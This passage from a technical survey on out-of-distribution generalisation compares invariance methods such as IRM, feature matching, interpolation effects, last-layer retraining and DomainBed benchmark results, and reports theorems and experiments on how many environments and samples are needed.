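The invariant features always match across environments, so each round keeps them. Each round also keeps some combinations of spurious features, because some match by coincidence when the group of environments is small. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of spurious directions that can match across m environments is at most about d_s/m, up to logarithmic factors, so a group of modest size removes at least half of them. The next group's covariances are drawn independently, so directions that matched by coincidence in one group are no more likely than others to match in the next.

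Halving 784 spurious directions ten times leaves fewer than one. Doubling the number of directions adds only one round but doubles the number of environments IRM needs. The theorem guarantees that, with very high probability, IFM finds the best invariant predictor in order log d_s rounds. The size of each group involves further logarithmic factors and unspecified constants, so a researcher can't use the theorem to work out how many hospitals to recruit.

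Using separate groups is important for the proof. A rough count of equations and unknowns suggests that if IFM matched all the environments in one step, it would need more than d/r environments, where d is the total number of dimensions. That number would still grow in proportion to d.

ERM and IRM can both fail in the same model when there are no more than d_s environments. For ERM, suppose the invariant features alone allow 69% accuracy and the spurious features are at least as noisy. A linear classifier that reaches 84% accuracy in every training environment must then get at least half its signal from the spurious features, so it does no better than chance when their means reverse.

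For IRM, let u·z_e be a feature built only from spurious ones. The best weight on it, twice the mean divided by the variance, equals 2 in every environment if uᵀΣₑu = uᵀμₑ for each e. Each equation describes an ellipsoid in d_s dimensions that passes through the origin. Chen and colleagues prove that up to d_s such ellipsoids always meet at a point other than the origin if the means are linearly independent. That point gives a purely spurious feature that satisfies IRM's constraint. In this model, then, the data contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and IRM needs more than d_s environments because of its objective.

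Even a logarithmic number of environments is more than the model requires. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that subtracts one environment's covariance from another's, as ISR-Cov later did, and recovers the invariant features exactly given unlimited data. They describe it as "extremely brittle" because it relies heavily on the exact form of the model. They were more interested in IFM because it resembles methods that people already use with neural networks, particularly correlation alignment (CORAL), which penalises differences in feature means and covariances between environments.

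The experiments used fewer environments than nuisance dimensions. One simulation had three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, with 3 to 15 training environments of 1,000 examples each. IFM had the highest test accuracy, and both IFM and CORAL needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

Chen and colleagues also added a row of 28 noise pixels to images of handwritten digits and split the images into 12 environments. During training, each digit had its own average noise pattern, which was the same in every environment, while the covariance of the noise varied between environments. In the test environments, the noise had no relation to the digit. They tried CORAL at one or several layers of a network instead of IFM, because IFM's matching stage doesn't use the labels to decide which features are informative and would have discarded the information about the digit.

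With three layers, ERM was 56.0% accurate and IRM 56.1%. Matching only the last layer raised accuracy to 65.2%. Matching every layer raised it to 75.5% when each layer had a separate group of environments, and to 77.9% when each layer used all the environments. The proof needs separate groups, but here they saved computation without improving accuracy. When all three layers had the same width, matching every layer gave only about 70.5%, compared with 67.2% for matching the last layer alone, so narrowing the layers seems to matter.

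These results support feature matching when the covariance of the nuisance features varies, as it did here by design. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its accuracy in the test environments, which would not be possible for a new source.

### When only the means differ

Zhou and colleagues study a case in which covariances don't help. There are d inputs, of which k dimensions are invariant and d − k are spurious. The label is a number Y that depends on the invariant features plus noise, and the spurious features are

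X_sp = μₑY + η,

where η is standard normal noise with the same distribution everywhere. Environments differ only in μₑ, which sets how strongly each spurious feature follows the label. Given the label, the covariance of the spurious features is the same in every environment, so a method like ISR-Cov has nothing to subtract.

They show that the invariant subspace is generally the only k-dimensional subspace with a stable relation to the label if the matrix F = Σ(μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ from the first section has full rank, d − k. With |E| environments, the rank of F is at most |E| − 1, so full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments, again one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

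The condition is sufficient, and Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments may be enough when the spurious variation has fewer dimensions or some other helpful structure. Without such structure, the condition is hard to avoid in this model. If F lacks full rank, all the environments have the same mean along some spurious direction. Swapping one invariant direction for this spurious one gives a different k-dimensional subspace whose relation to the label is equally stable in training, and the two subspaces can't be told apart with any amount of data from the same environments.

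Having enough environments still leaves the question of how much data to collect. Given n examples from each environment, the smallest achievable squared error in the estimated subspace is of order

k(d − k) / (n|E|).

The numerator is the number of quantities needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, because each of the k directions can tilt towards any of the other d − k directions. The denominator is the total number of examples. The error is a distance between the true and estimated subspaces, so the formula doesn't directly give a classifier's accuracy.

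With k = 4, the numerator is 4 × 16 = 64 for 20 inputs and 4 × 196 = 784 for 200 inputs, so ten times as many inputs require about 12 times as much data for the same error. The full-rank condition also raises the minimum number of environments from 17 to 197. If the number of environments rises that far, the number of examples needed from each hardly changes. Nearly all the extra data has to come from new environments, which are usually harder to obtain than more examples from existing ones.

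This rate applies when the environments differ enough that a slightly wrong subspace looks measurably less stable than the right one. Zhou and colleagues assume this rather than derive it for every case, and they also assume some technical conditions on the Gaussian data. The method that achieves the rate may be too slow to use.

### Why diversity matters more than the number of environments

The separation γ measures how much the environments differ, using the spurious feature that varies most between them. In the model where the label drives the shifts, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

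n* = k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

With fewer than half this number, no estimator can guarantee an error below a fixed constant. With more than twice this number, some estimator has squared error at most of order k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²). Halving the separation γ therefore quadruples the data needed, and reducing it from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the data needed by 36. If γ is zero, the environments have identical distributions in this model, so no amount of data is enough.

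Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones. A hospital with a different scanner and different referral patterns may therefore help more than several hospitals that share both.

The formula also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least proportional to γ², which a large γ doesn't guarantee. With spurious means of (2, 0) and (0, 2), γ is large because the gap in each coordinate is 2, but F has eigenvalues of 8 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, 1), the combination on which IRM failed. The required data grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks, and at zero the formula offers no guarantee.

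The same caution applies to a simple check that Zhou and colleagues recommend before choosing a method. A researcher first trains a model by ERM and takes its learned features. They then calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, and the gap between its highest and lowest correlations. A small median gap is a reason to collect data from more varied environments. A large median gap is encouraging, but the check could still miss a stable combination of unstable features.

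### The cost of searching

Even when the data are sufficient to identify the invariant features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues show this in the construction described earlier, which hides one invariant direction among many inputs. They take data from a sparse-recovery problem, in which the label depends on a single unknown combination of a few inputs, and add one spurious input. Exhaustive search scores each candidate direction by how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty if its covariance with the label differs between environments. The true direction has the highest score, and the search can find it from a polynomial number of examples, but only in exponential time.

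Two environments are enough for this result because there is only one spurious input, and its changing covariance with the label makes it easy to detect. Once that input is removed, the remaining difficulty is finding the predictive combination, which would be just as hard with a single environment and no nuisance. The result is therefore more informative about the difficulty of learning from many inputs than about the difficulty of removing a nuisance.

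The result also assumes that sparse recovery is hard. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted-clique problem of finding a fully connected group of points hidden in a large random network, which researchers widely believe is intractable at the relevant sizes. They don't claim that the hardness of planted clique implies their assumption. They also show that a simpler version of the sparse problem is easy, because the covariance between each input and the label reveals the hidden direction.

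They list four kinds of structure that make efficient recovery possible:

- The invariant subspace may be sparse, meaning that it involves only a few inputs. A search can then test small sets of inputs, and the data needed grows with k log d instead of k(d − k). With k = 4, going from 20 to 200 inputs multiplies the requirement by about 1.8, if the best set stands out equally clearly. There are 4,845 sets of four inputs to test in the smaller problem and about 65 million in the larger one, so this remains practical only while k is small.
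- There may be a matrix, computed by comparing environments, whose eigenvalues clearly separate the invariant directions from the spurious ones. The covariance difference in ISR-Cov is one such matrix when the noise levels differ enough.
- Simple statistics such as correlations may vary between environments for the spurious features and stay constant for the invariant ones. Testing each feature separately is then enough, and the number of examples needed per environment grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.
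- The invariant and spurious features may be uncorrelated within each environment, which also allows separate tests of each feature.

The list helps explain why a nuisance that occupies many pixels can still be easy to remove. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds roughly satisfy the condition on simple statistics, because their nuisances are low-dimensional and shift strongly. Subtle shifts spread over many dimensions can weaken every condition on the list except sparsity.

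### What the synthetic experiments test

Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 20 inputs, four of them invariant, and four environments, except when varying one of these numbers. They included spurious inputs that partly mimicked the stable behaviour of the invariant ones. Each method had to identify the invariant inputs, and its score was the fraction of its choices that were correct.

Exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer samples. On a fixed dataset, accuracy rose steadily with computation, from testing inputs one at a time, through adding them greedily and keeping several candidate sets, to testing every set. We would expect this pattern if search were the bottleneck, but the simulations don't reproduce the construction in the hardness proof, and a better fast method might narrow the gap.

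Other runs changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant inputs from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Diversity had the largest effect. Choosing four of 20 inputs at random would give an average accuracy of 0.20, so at the lowest separation the selection was no better than chance. But the comparison between rows depends on the ranges the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that diversity always matters more than sample size.

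The default setting also has too few environments to meet the full-rank condition. Sixteen spurious dimensions would require 17 environments, and the simulations had four. The matrix F can then have a rank of at most three, which leaves at least 13 independent spurious directions along which the environments don't differ. F's smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, so neither the full-rank theorem nor the formula for n* covers these runs.

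Selection could still succeed because the task was easier than the one in the theorem. The invariant features were individual inputs, so an algorithm only had to choose among 4,845 sets of four inputs. The 13 hidden directions are typically mixtures of several inputs, which were not candidates. Knowing that the invariant features were individual inputs effectively made up for the 13 missing environments.

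The experiments therefore support the general claim that diversity and sample size matter, but they don't test whether d − k + 1 environments are needed when the invariant features can lie in any direction. This is important for images because an animal's shape is not a subset of the pixels, so a method that selects individual features needs a representation that has already separated shape from background.

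### Guarantees for environments drawn at random

The results so far depend on detailed models of how the spurious features vary. A more general approach treats environments like data points and assumes that the training environments are a random sample from some population. The question is then how many are needed for a model that works on all of them to work on most of the others too. The model may use spurious features as long as they rarely cause it to fail in that population.

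*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that can return more than one label. A diagnostic system, for example, could return both "pneumonia" and "healthy" for an ambiguous X-ray. The predictor succeeds in an environment if, for every label, the set it returns includes that label in a large enough share of the cases where it is the true label. Returning every label would always succeed, so the aim is also to keep the sets small.

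Their negative result uses a version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is, that counts environments instead of data points. This dimension is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every subset, some predictor in the class succeeds on exactly the environments in that subset. With one input, linear predictors have a dimension of at most twice the number of labels. With two or more inputs and no restriction on the environments, the dimension is infinite. In that case, no finite number of training environments can guarantee that every linear predictor that succeeds on all of them will succeed on most new ones.

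The guarantee returns if the inputs for each label are Gaussian and their covariance matrix is the same in every environment except for its overall scale. The number of environments needed is then of order

|Y|²(d + log(|Y|/δ)) / ε²,

where |Y| is the number of labels, d is the number of inputs, ε is the permitted share of new environments in which the predictor fails, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee doesn't hold. For two labels, 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, this comes to more than 300,000 environments if the unspecified constant is 1. The bound shows that learning is possible in principle, but it isn't a practical target.

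Tsibulsky and colleagues need covariances that vary little, because restricting the population makes the training environments more informative about environments the algorithm hasn't seen. Chen and colleagues need the covariances to vary in every direction, because variation among the training environments helps an algorithm identify spurious features.

The guarantee in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) requires at least one classifier in the class under consideration to have reasonably low error in every environment, but it doesn't require the environments to take any particular form. The algorithm chooses the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training environment. ERM can fail here because it minimises the average error. If one classifier has an error of 30% everywhere, and another has no errors in half of the environments and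 50% in the rest, ERM selects the second because its average error is 25%.

Their measure, the domain shattering dimension, depends on a target error τ and a margin α. It is the size of the largest set of environments that the class can split in every possible way, so that for each subset some classifier has an error below τ − α on all of its environments and above τ on all the others. If this dimension is G and there are n training environments, the share of new environments in which the chosen classifier's error exceeds τ is at most of order

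(G log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

This requires the best classifier's error to be below the target by slightly more than the margin. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for the family with a few environments added, so the dimension is close to the right measure of how many environments one needs.

The domain shattering dimension is at most of order v log(1/α), where v is the ordinary VC dimension of the classifiers, so it is finite for linear classifiers even though the corresponding dimension for set-valued predictors is infinite. The margin probably explains much of this difference, since the set-valued result counts an environment as a failure however narrowly the predictor misses the target. The bound of Dwork and colleagues also grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero.

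For linear classifiers on 784 inputs, v is 785, so the worst-case bound still grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but it can be far too pessimistic. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the environments are similar enough, in a sense that depends on the classifiers, the domain shattering dimension is only 1. So a nuisance spread over thousands of pixels doesn't increase the number of environments needed, as long as it doesn't make the classifiers' errors differ much between environments.

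Even here, the family of environments must be restricted in some way. The assumption that one classifier works everywhere rules out, for instance, two environments with the same pictures and opposite labels. The guarantee also covers only new environments from the same population as the training environments. If no hospital in that population reverses the relation between scanner and disease, a classifier that would fail under such a reversal can still satisfy the guarantee, whereas the theorems about IRM and IFM concern a classifier's performance under that kind of reversal.

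## Classifiers that fit the training data perfectly

Most theorems about IRM and competing methods assume unlimited data from each environment. With limited data, a model that has more adjustable weights than training examples can usually classify every training example correctly, which is called interpolation. Interpolation can make an invariance method fail even when it has enough environments. This failure depends on the number of inputs or features relative to the number of examples, so it can occur even when the nuisance has only one dimension.

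### Why penalties and weights lose their force

A linear classifier with weights w fits n training examples exactly if w·xᵢ = yᵢ for each of them. This gives n equations in d unknowns, where d is the number of input features. If d is at least n and the example vectors are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips. Putting each example on the correct side of a plane is a weaker requirement. With coin-flip labels, it can be met about half the time when there are twice as many examples as dimensions. With real labels, which the inputs help to predict, it can often be met with even more examples.

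Once a classifier separates the training data, multiplying all its weights by a constant above 1 changes no predictions but raises every margin m = y·f(x), the score in favour of the correct label. The log loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. IRMv1 averages the slope m/(1 + eᵐ) over an environment's examples and penalises the square of that average. If every margin is 10, the squared slope is about 0.0000002, so even with λ at 10,000 the penalty adds only 0.002 per environment, and doubling the weights removes nearly all of that. Any separating classifier can therefore make this penalty nearly zero by scaling up its weights, whichever features it uses. The REx penalty also shrinks towards zero, because losses that are all near zero hardly vary between environments.

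Group weights have the same problem, since multiplying a loss near zero by 20 leaves it near zero. Gradient descent on the log loss converges to the max-margin classifier if it runs for long enough on separable data. That classifier has to keep every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary, and this condition does not depend on the group weights.

But the convergence is slow, so weights can still matter in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues took data in which the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label, then duplicated the examples on one side until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, but the networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature. In their analysis of linear classifiers, the spurious feature's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time.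 Halving the share reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

### A theorem about separating rules

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that the problem goes beyond particular penalties. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the input in an environment with parameter θ is

x ~ N(y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s, σ²I).

Here μ_c is the invariant signal and μ_s is the spurious signal, which is orthogonal to μ_c. The parameter θ, between −1 and 1, sets how the nuisance relates to the label. The two training environments have N₁ and N₂ examples, N in total, and d is larger than N.

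The nuisance varies in one direction and there are two environments, which meets the linear threshold for IRM. With unlimited data, comparing the two environments would reveal μ_s.

A classifier's robust error is its error rate in the worst environment, over all θ from −1 to 1. For a linear classifier w, the error rate at θ is

Q( (w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c and both are positive, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the robust error is at least one half.

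Wald and colleagues measure how well a classifier separates the data by its normalised margin γ, the smallest distance from a training example to the boundary, divided by the typical length of the noise, σ√d. Their theorem covers any sample sizes above 65 and any positive γ up to 1/(4√N). The first environment has θ₁ = 1, and θ₂ must be greater than −N₁γ/√(288N₂), which always allows θ₂ = 0. For some choice of signal strengths, noise level and dimension, three statements then each hold with probability of at least 99%:

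- Their own two-stage algorithm, which does not interpolate, has a robust error below any target chosen in advance.
- Separating the data is easy. Simply averaging yᵢxᵢ over all the examples gives a classifier with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
- Every learning rule whose classifier separates the data with normalised margin γ has a robust error of at least one half.

The last statement applies to rules that are given the environment each example came from. If the target error is small enough, μ_c is itself an invariant classifier that separates the data, but no rule can reliably pick it out from the many other separating classifiers. This result requires the directions of μ_c and μ_s to be random, since otherwise a rule could return the right classifier without learning anything from the data.

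### Why separation forces reliance on the nuisance

The proof first shows that only the component of w in the span of the N training examples matters. This span is a small subspace of the d-dimensional space, and the examples give no information about the directions of μ_c and μ_s outside it. Any component of w outside the span is therefore nearly orthogonal to both μ_c and μ_s when d is large.

That leaves classifiers of the form w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ is the influence of example i. We set σ² = 1/d, so that each example's noise has a length of about 1, and θ₂ = 0. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the margin on example i comes mostly from its own noise and is about βᵢ. The theorem assumes the signals are too weak to provide the margin instead, so a classifier that separates the data must have βᵢ of at least about γ for a typical example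 in the first environment.

The same influences determine how much w relies on each signal. Its product with μ_s is about ‖μ_s‖² times the sum of the βᵢ in the first environment, because the nuisance has no relation to the label in the second. An invariant classifier would need that sum to be zero. Separation makes it at least about N₁γ. If w has length 1, the influences in the second environment can add up to at most about √N₂, which limits how far they can strengthen the invariant signal. Apart from constants, the spurious part wins whenever

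‖μ_s‖² / ‖μ_c‖² ≥ 1 + √N₂ / (N₁γ).

With 800 and 100 examples and γ at its largest permitted value, 1/120, the right-hand side is 2.5, so a spurious signal about 1.6 times as long as the invariant one is enough. If γ is ten times smaller, the right-hand side rises to 16 and the spurious signal must be four times as long. The theorem proves only that such unfavourable settings exist for any margin, not that interpolation always fails.

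### A two-stage alternative

The algorithm of Wald and colleagues splits each environment's data in half. It first averages yx over one half of each environment, which gives two classifiers, w₁ and w₂, each roughly μ_c + θₑμ_s plus noise. It then uses the other halves to choose the coefficients v₁ and v₂ in the combined classifier v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. It makes the scores agree with the labels as strongly as possible, subject to the positive examples having the same average score in both environments.

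With enough data, the equal-score condition forces v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ to zero, which cancels μ_s. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the algorithm discards w₁ and keeps w₂. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1/2, it sets v₁ = −1/2 and v₂ = 1, which leaves half of μ_c. The first environment's examples then have negative influence, which is impossible for a rule that must classify each of them correctly. The constraint is effective in the second stage because the algorithm fits only two numbers to many fresh examples.

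Wald and colleagues simulated this setting with 800 examples at θ = 1, 100 at θ = 0 and a spurious signal twice as long as the invariant one. They compared ERM with IRMv1, a version of REx, two methods that match feature distributions (including CORAL) and group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. Somewhere above 100 dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage faded as the dimension grew, with IRM becoming practically identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm did not fit the training data perfectly and stayed robust.

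They also trained classifiers on Waterbirds, using random combinations of features from a fixed, pre-trained network, and varied the number of combinations up to about 2,500. They wanted the rate of missed positives to be similar on land and water backgrounds. Penalising the difference worked until there were about 1,000 combinations, when the classifier began to fit all the training images and the penalty stopped having any effect. In a modified version of the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap by a modest 20% on average at every number of combinations, even when the classifier fit all the training images.

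### When interpolation does less harm

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can separate its training data and still rely mostly on the invariant feature. The paper studies data with one invariant feature, one spurious feature on a larger scale, and a large number of noise features. But max-margin classifiers rely more on large-scale features, because a small weight on one of them produces a large margin. On this data, they use the spurious feature to classify most examples and the noise features to memorise the exceptions.

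Whitening rescales and rotates the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which removes this preference. Holstege and colleagues derive the resulting weights when noise features outnumber examples. In their main simulation, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and both features have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before the spurious one is scaled up. For those values, the formula gives the invariant feature a contribution of about 0.97 to the score and the spurious feature about 0.02, even though the classifier fits every training example.

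This does not contradict the theorem. Wald and colleagues require the squared length of each signal, relative to the noise, to be at most a small constant divided by the sample size N, so the signal must get weaker as the sample grows, while Holstege and colleagues keep the invariant signal fixed. Interpolation is most dangerous when the invariant feature is faint in each example and the classifier has to use the example's noise to fit its label.

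On Waterbirds, whitening the last-layer features of a trained network before fitting a linear classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it made no significant difference. Whitening helps when the spurious features have the largest variance, which is not guaranteed for a new nuisance. These classifiers used regularisation, so the experiments do not directly test classifiers that fit the training data perfectly.

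### Geometric skew

Classifiers that fit the training data perfectly can rely on the background, represented by a single number, even when the animal's shape always predicts the correct label. A few training images of cows on sand prevent this when the shape is also represented by a single number, but Nagarajan and colleagues show why such images help less when it takes many features to describe the shape.

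In experiments on handwritten digits, the shortest weight vector that separates the digits with a margin of 1 grew longer as the number of training images increased. The experiments do not prove that this must happen, but the suspected reason is that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images.

Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that uses only the shape and separates all the training pictures with a margin of 1. Let w_min be the same for only the minority, the pictures with the unusual background. There are far fewer of these, so w_min is much shorter than w_all, and this difference in length is called the geometric skew. The max-margin classifier is the shortest vector that separates all the pictures with the same margin, so it can be shorter than w_all by using the background for the majority and the shape mainly for the minority.

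If the background is coded as +1 or −1 and w_sp is its weight in the max-margin classifier, then

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

The upper bound has a short proof. On minority pictures, the background lowers the margin by w_sp, so the shape has to contribute a margin of 1 + w_sp. This requires a vector of length at least (1 + w_sp)‖w_min‖. But the whole classifier has length at most ‖w_all‖, because w_all is itself a valid solution.

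If w_min is one-sixteenth as long as w_all, the background's weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the background then lowers the margin of a majority picture by at least 1, which moves the majority pictures closest to the boundary onto it or past it. If w_min is instead 90% as long as w_all, the weight is at most 0.11.

To test the idea in a neural network, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and made its colour correlate with the class during training only. The network's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the correlation changed. In another experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no relation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test image was green. They attribute this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two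 colour channels. The nuisance feature in the first experiment was very simple, so the high dimensionality that mattered was in the photographs' other features.

### When the background alone separates the labels

*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) considers spurious features that take one fixed value for each label in each environment. E environments then produce only 2E distinct values of these features. In a space with d_e spurious dimensions, a plane can usually split d_e or fewer points into any two groups. If E is less than d_e/2, the spurious features alone will therefore probably separate the labels in all the training environments at once.

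With a background of 784 independent pixels and fewer than 392 environments, some classifier that uses only the background would make no errors in any training environment. More examples from the same environments would not prevent this. Since no other classifier can do better, this one satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate.

One of Deng and Jia's examples needs only one spurious dimension. The spurious feature is 1 or −1 in the first environment, depending on the label, and 0.5 or −0.5 in the second. Its sign predicts the label perfectly in both training environments, but is always wrong in a third environment where the signs are reversed. The argument is weaker when backgrounds vary a lot within an environment, because the training data then contain many more than 2E distinct values.

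### Retraining the last layer

The main practical response is to keep most of the trained network unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which first trains the whole network by ERM on all the training data. It then replaces the last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction, with a new one fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset in which every combination of label and nuisance is equally common.

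This can work only if ERM has learned the invariant features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%, so the first two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. All these networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but other datasets gave similar results without pre-training.

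Retraining the last layer on balanced validation data produced large gains on four benchmarks:

| Dataset and task | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Mean, ERM | Mean, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour in photographs of faces | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
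| CivilComments: whether a comment is toxic | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Mean accuracy falls because it is weighted by each group's share of the training data, where the spurious feature is useful. DFR did about as well as group DRO, which had worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% but requires nuisance labels for the whole training set.

The new layer, like the second stage of Wald and colleagues' algorithm, is fitted to examples that the network was not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this held-out data worked significantly better than reused training data. The balanced sets were small compared with the number of features, so they added a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged the results from ten random balanced subsets.

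Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested where the improvement comes from. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Using the same four benchmarks, they varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer generally beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and did worse than ERM when they were less balanced. Its accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance as the held-out data.

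So the benefit comes mainly from the balance. Retraining only the last layer to get that balance takes little compute and is sometimes more reliable. On CelebA, giving the rarer class more weight while training the whole network led to poor worst-group accuracy, but Hill and colleagues recovered the best ERM result by balancing the classes when they retrained that network's last layer. They attribute the difference to unstable training of the full network, which a linear fit on fixed features avoids.

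One of the method's two main requirements is that the network already represents the invariant features. This can fail when the nuisance is both perfectly predictive and much easier to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. They could recover the vehicle accurately from the network's features when the digit matched it in 99% of training images, but not when it matched in all of them. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Selecting features from all layers for the new classifier significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

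The nuisance must also be simple enough to record and balance. DFR keeps every example from the smallest group and cuts the other groups to the same size. Balancing the Waterbirds training set this way would leave 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 of 4,795. Images can't be grouped this way by a scanner signature that differs from image to image, and if a hospital treats almost no healthy patients, balancing would leave very few examples.

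*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared DFR with other corrections under conditions closer to these, with little data and very small minority groups. The need for group labels was a serious obstacle, because people often cannot annotate the nuisance by hand and an automatic tool struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The validation sets also contained too few minority examples to choose a model or its settings reliably. Methods that first analyse which parts of an image a network relies on generally did better than DFR and group DRO. The most consistent of them adds altered copies of the training images to break the spurious correlation.

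## Invariance methods against plain training on benchmarks

On standard image benchmarks, invariance methods have no reliable advantage over ERM. They sometimes do better on artificial datasets such as ColoredMNIST, but the advantage mostly disappears on real photographs. High-dimensional nuisance features are one of at least four possible reasons.

### The DomainBed comparison

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the original IRM paper, released DomainBed, a software framework for training and tuning every method in the same way. It has seven datasets, each with several environments, and tests each method on environments held out from training. The standard configuration tries 20 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ, and repeats the search three times.

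How researchers choose among those combinations affects the result. IRM is the same as ERM when λ is zero, so picking λ by accuracy in the test environment will rarely do much worse than ERM and may do better by luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended choosing settings with held-out data from the training environments, or by leaving out each training environment in turn.

No method clearly beat ERM in their comparison on seven datasets, but it is hard to tell why from those datasets. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that two of the seven consist of modified handwritten digits and four combine unrelated datasets with similar labels. They consider only one realistic, and its mix of labels differs greatly between environments. Unrelated datasets can differ in many ways at once, so a poor result for IRM doesn't show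 which difference caused it.

### Later comparisons with pre-trained networks

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) used DomainBed to compare methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the nuisance is gender. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, from ImageNet pre-training.

They defined the environments in two ways. In the "known groups" version, each combination of label and nuisance is its own environment. In the "mixed" version, there are two environments with equal shares of the common combinations, but the second has twice as many of the rare ones. They also repeated the training with 10% of the labels changed at random. Worst-group accuracies were:

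| Dataset and environments | Wrong labels | ERM | IRM | REx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, known groups | none | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 84.9% |
| Waterbirds, known groups | 10% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Waterbirds, mixed | none | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Waterbirds, mixed | 10% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% | 65.6% |
| CelebA, known groups | none | 88.1% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
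| CelebA, known groups | 10% | 63.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% | 63.0% |
| CelebA, mixed | none | 71.7% | 75.4% | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| CelebA, mixed | 10% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% | 61.7% |

No method is consistently best. IRM's largest lead over ERM is 3.7 points, on the mixed CelebA data, but IRM's result there has a reported uncertainty of 4.3 points. Qiao and Low used validation data from the test distribution to choose the settings, which should have favoured methods with an extra penalty to tune, but ERM still performed about as well.

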